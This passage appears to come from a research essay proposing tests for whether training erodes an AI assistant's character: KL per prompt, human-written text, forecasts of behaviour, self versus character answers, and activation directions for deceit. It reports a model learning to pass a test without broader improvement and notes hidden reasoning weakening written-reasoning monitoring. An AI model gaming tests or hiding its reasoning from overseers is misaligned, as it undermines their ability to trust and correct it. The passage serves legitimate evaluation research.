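The KL results should stay separate for each prompt, because an average can hide a large change on a rare prompt. Comparing equally rewarded voices shows whether training has done more than reweight answers by their reward. If warm and formal answers receive the same reward, and the reference model gives three warm answers for each formal one, reweighting alone would keep the ratio at 3 to 1, so a ratio of 30 to 1 at a later checkpoint must have another cause.

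When testing checkpoints on human writing, the developer should first find the temperature at which each one predicts best. A model that has only become overconfident will then regain most of the accuracy it lost, and any remaining gap is better evidence of lost knowledge. Diaries, forum threads and letters should have separate scores, since a model could get better at predicting essays while getting worse at predicting what teenagers write. The writing also has to come from people, which is increasingly hard to guarantee for recent text.

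The forecasts are the most direct test of the character anchor. Marks and colleagues ask whether the system would ever surprise someone who fully understood the assistant's character. A developer could test this by giving people a description of the character and a set of unfamiliar tasks, asking them to predict what the system will do, and scoring their predictions at every checkpoint. If accuracy falls while the assistant's conversation stays just as warm, reward is probably shaping its actions in ways that its character doesn't explain. The scores would be comparable only if ordinary sources of difficulty, such as the number of options in a task, stayed about the same across checkpoints.

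A simpler check is to ask a model what it thinks and what Claude thinks. Kutasov and colleagues found that the two answers differed after training on the constitution, and that a gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character. A widening gap would mean the model had learned facts about the character without adopting it.

Tests of internal activity will probably become more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less about why it acted. If base-model directions for traits such as deceit still track a checkpoint's behavior, developers can use human examples of deceit to look for it. If the directions no longer track behavior, the model may have become less human internally, or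 training may only have moved the same concepts to new directions. Testing new directions derived from human text would help distinguish these possibilities.

The same set of tests should include variety and steerability, but as measures of the model's repertoire. If both fall while forecasts of the assistant's behaviour remain accurate, the model has lost characters but kept the character anchor. The anchor is failing if the forecasts get worse, even when variety and steerability hold steady. Developers should not use any of these tests as training targets, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed how a model can learn to pass one without improving much elsewhere.
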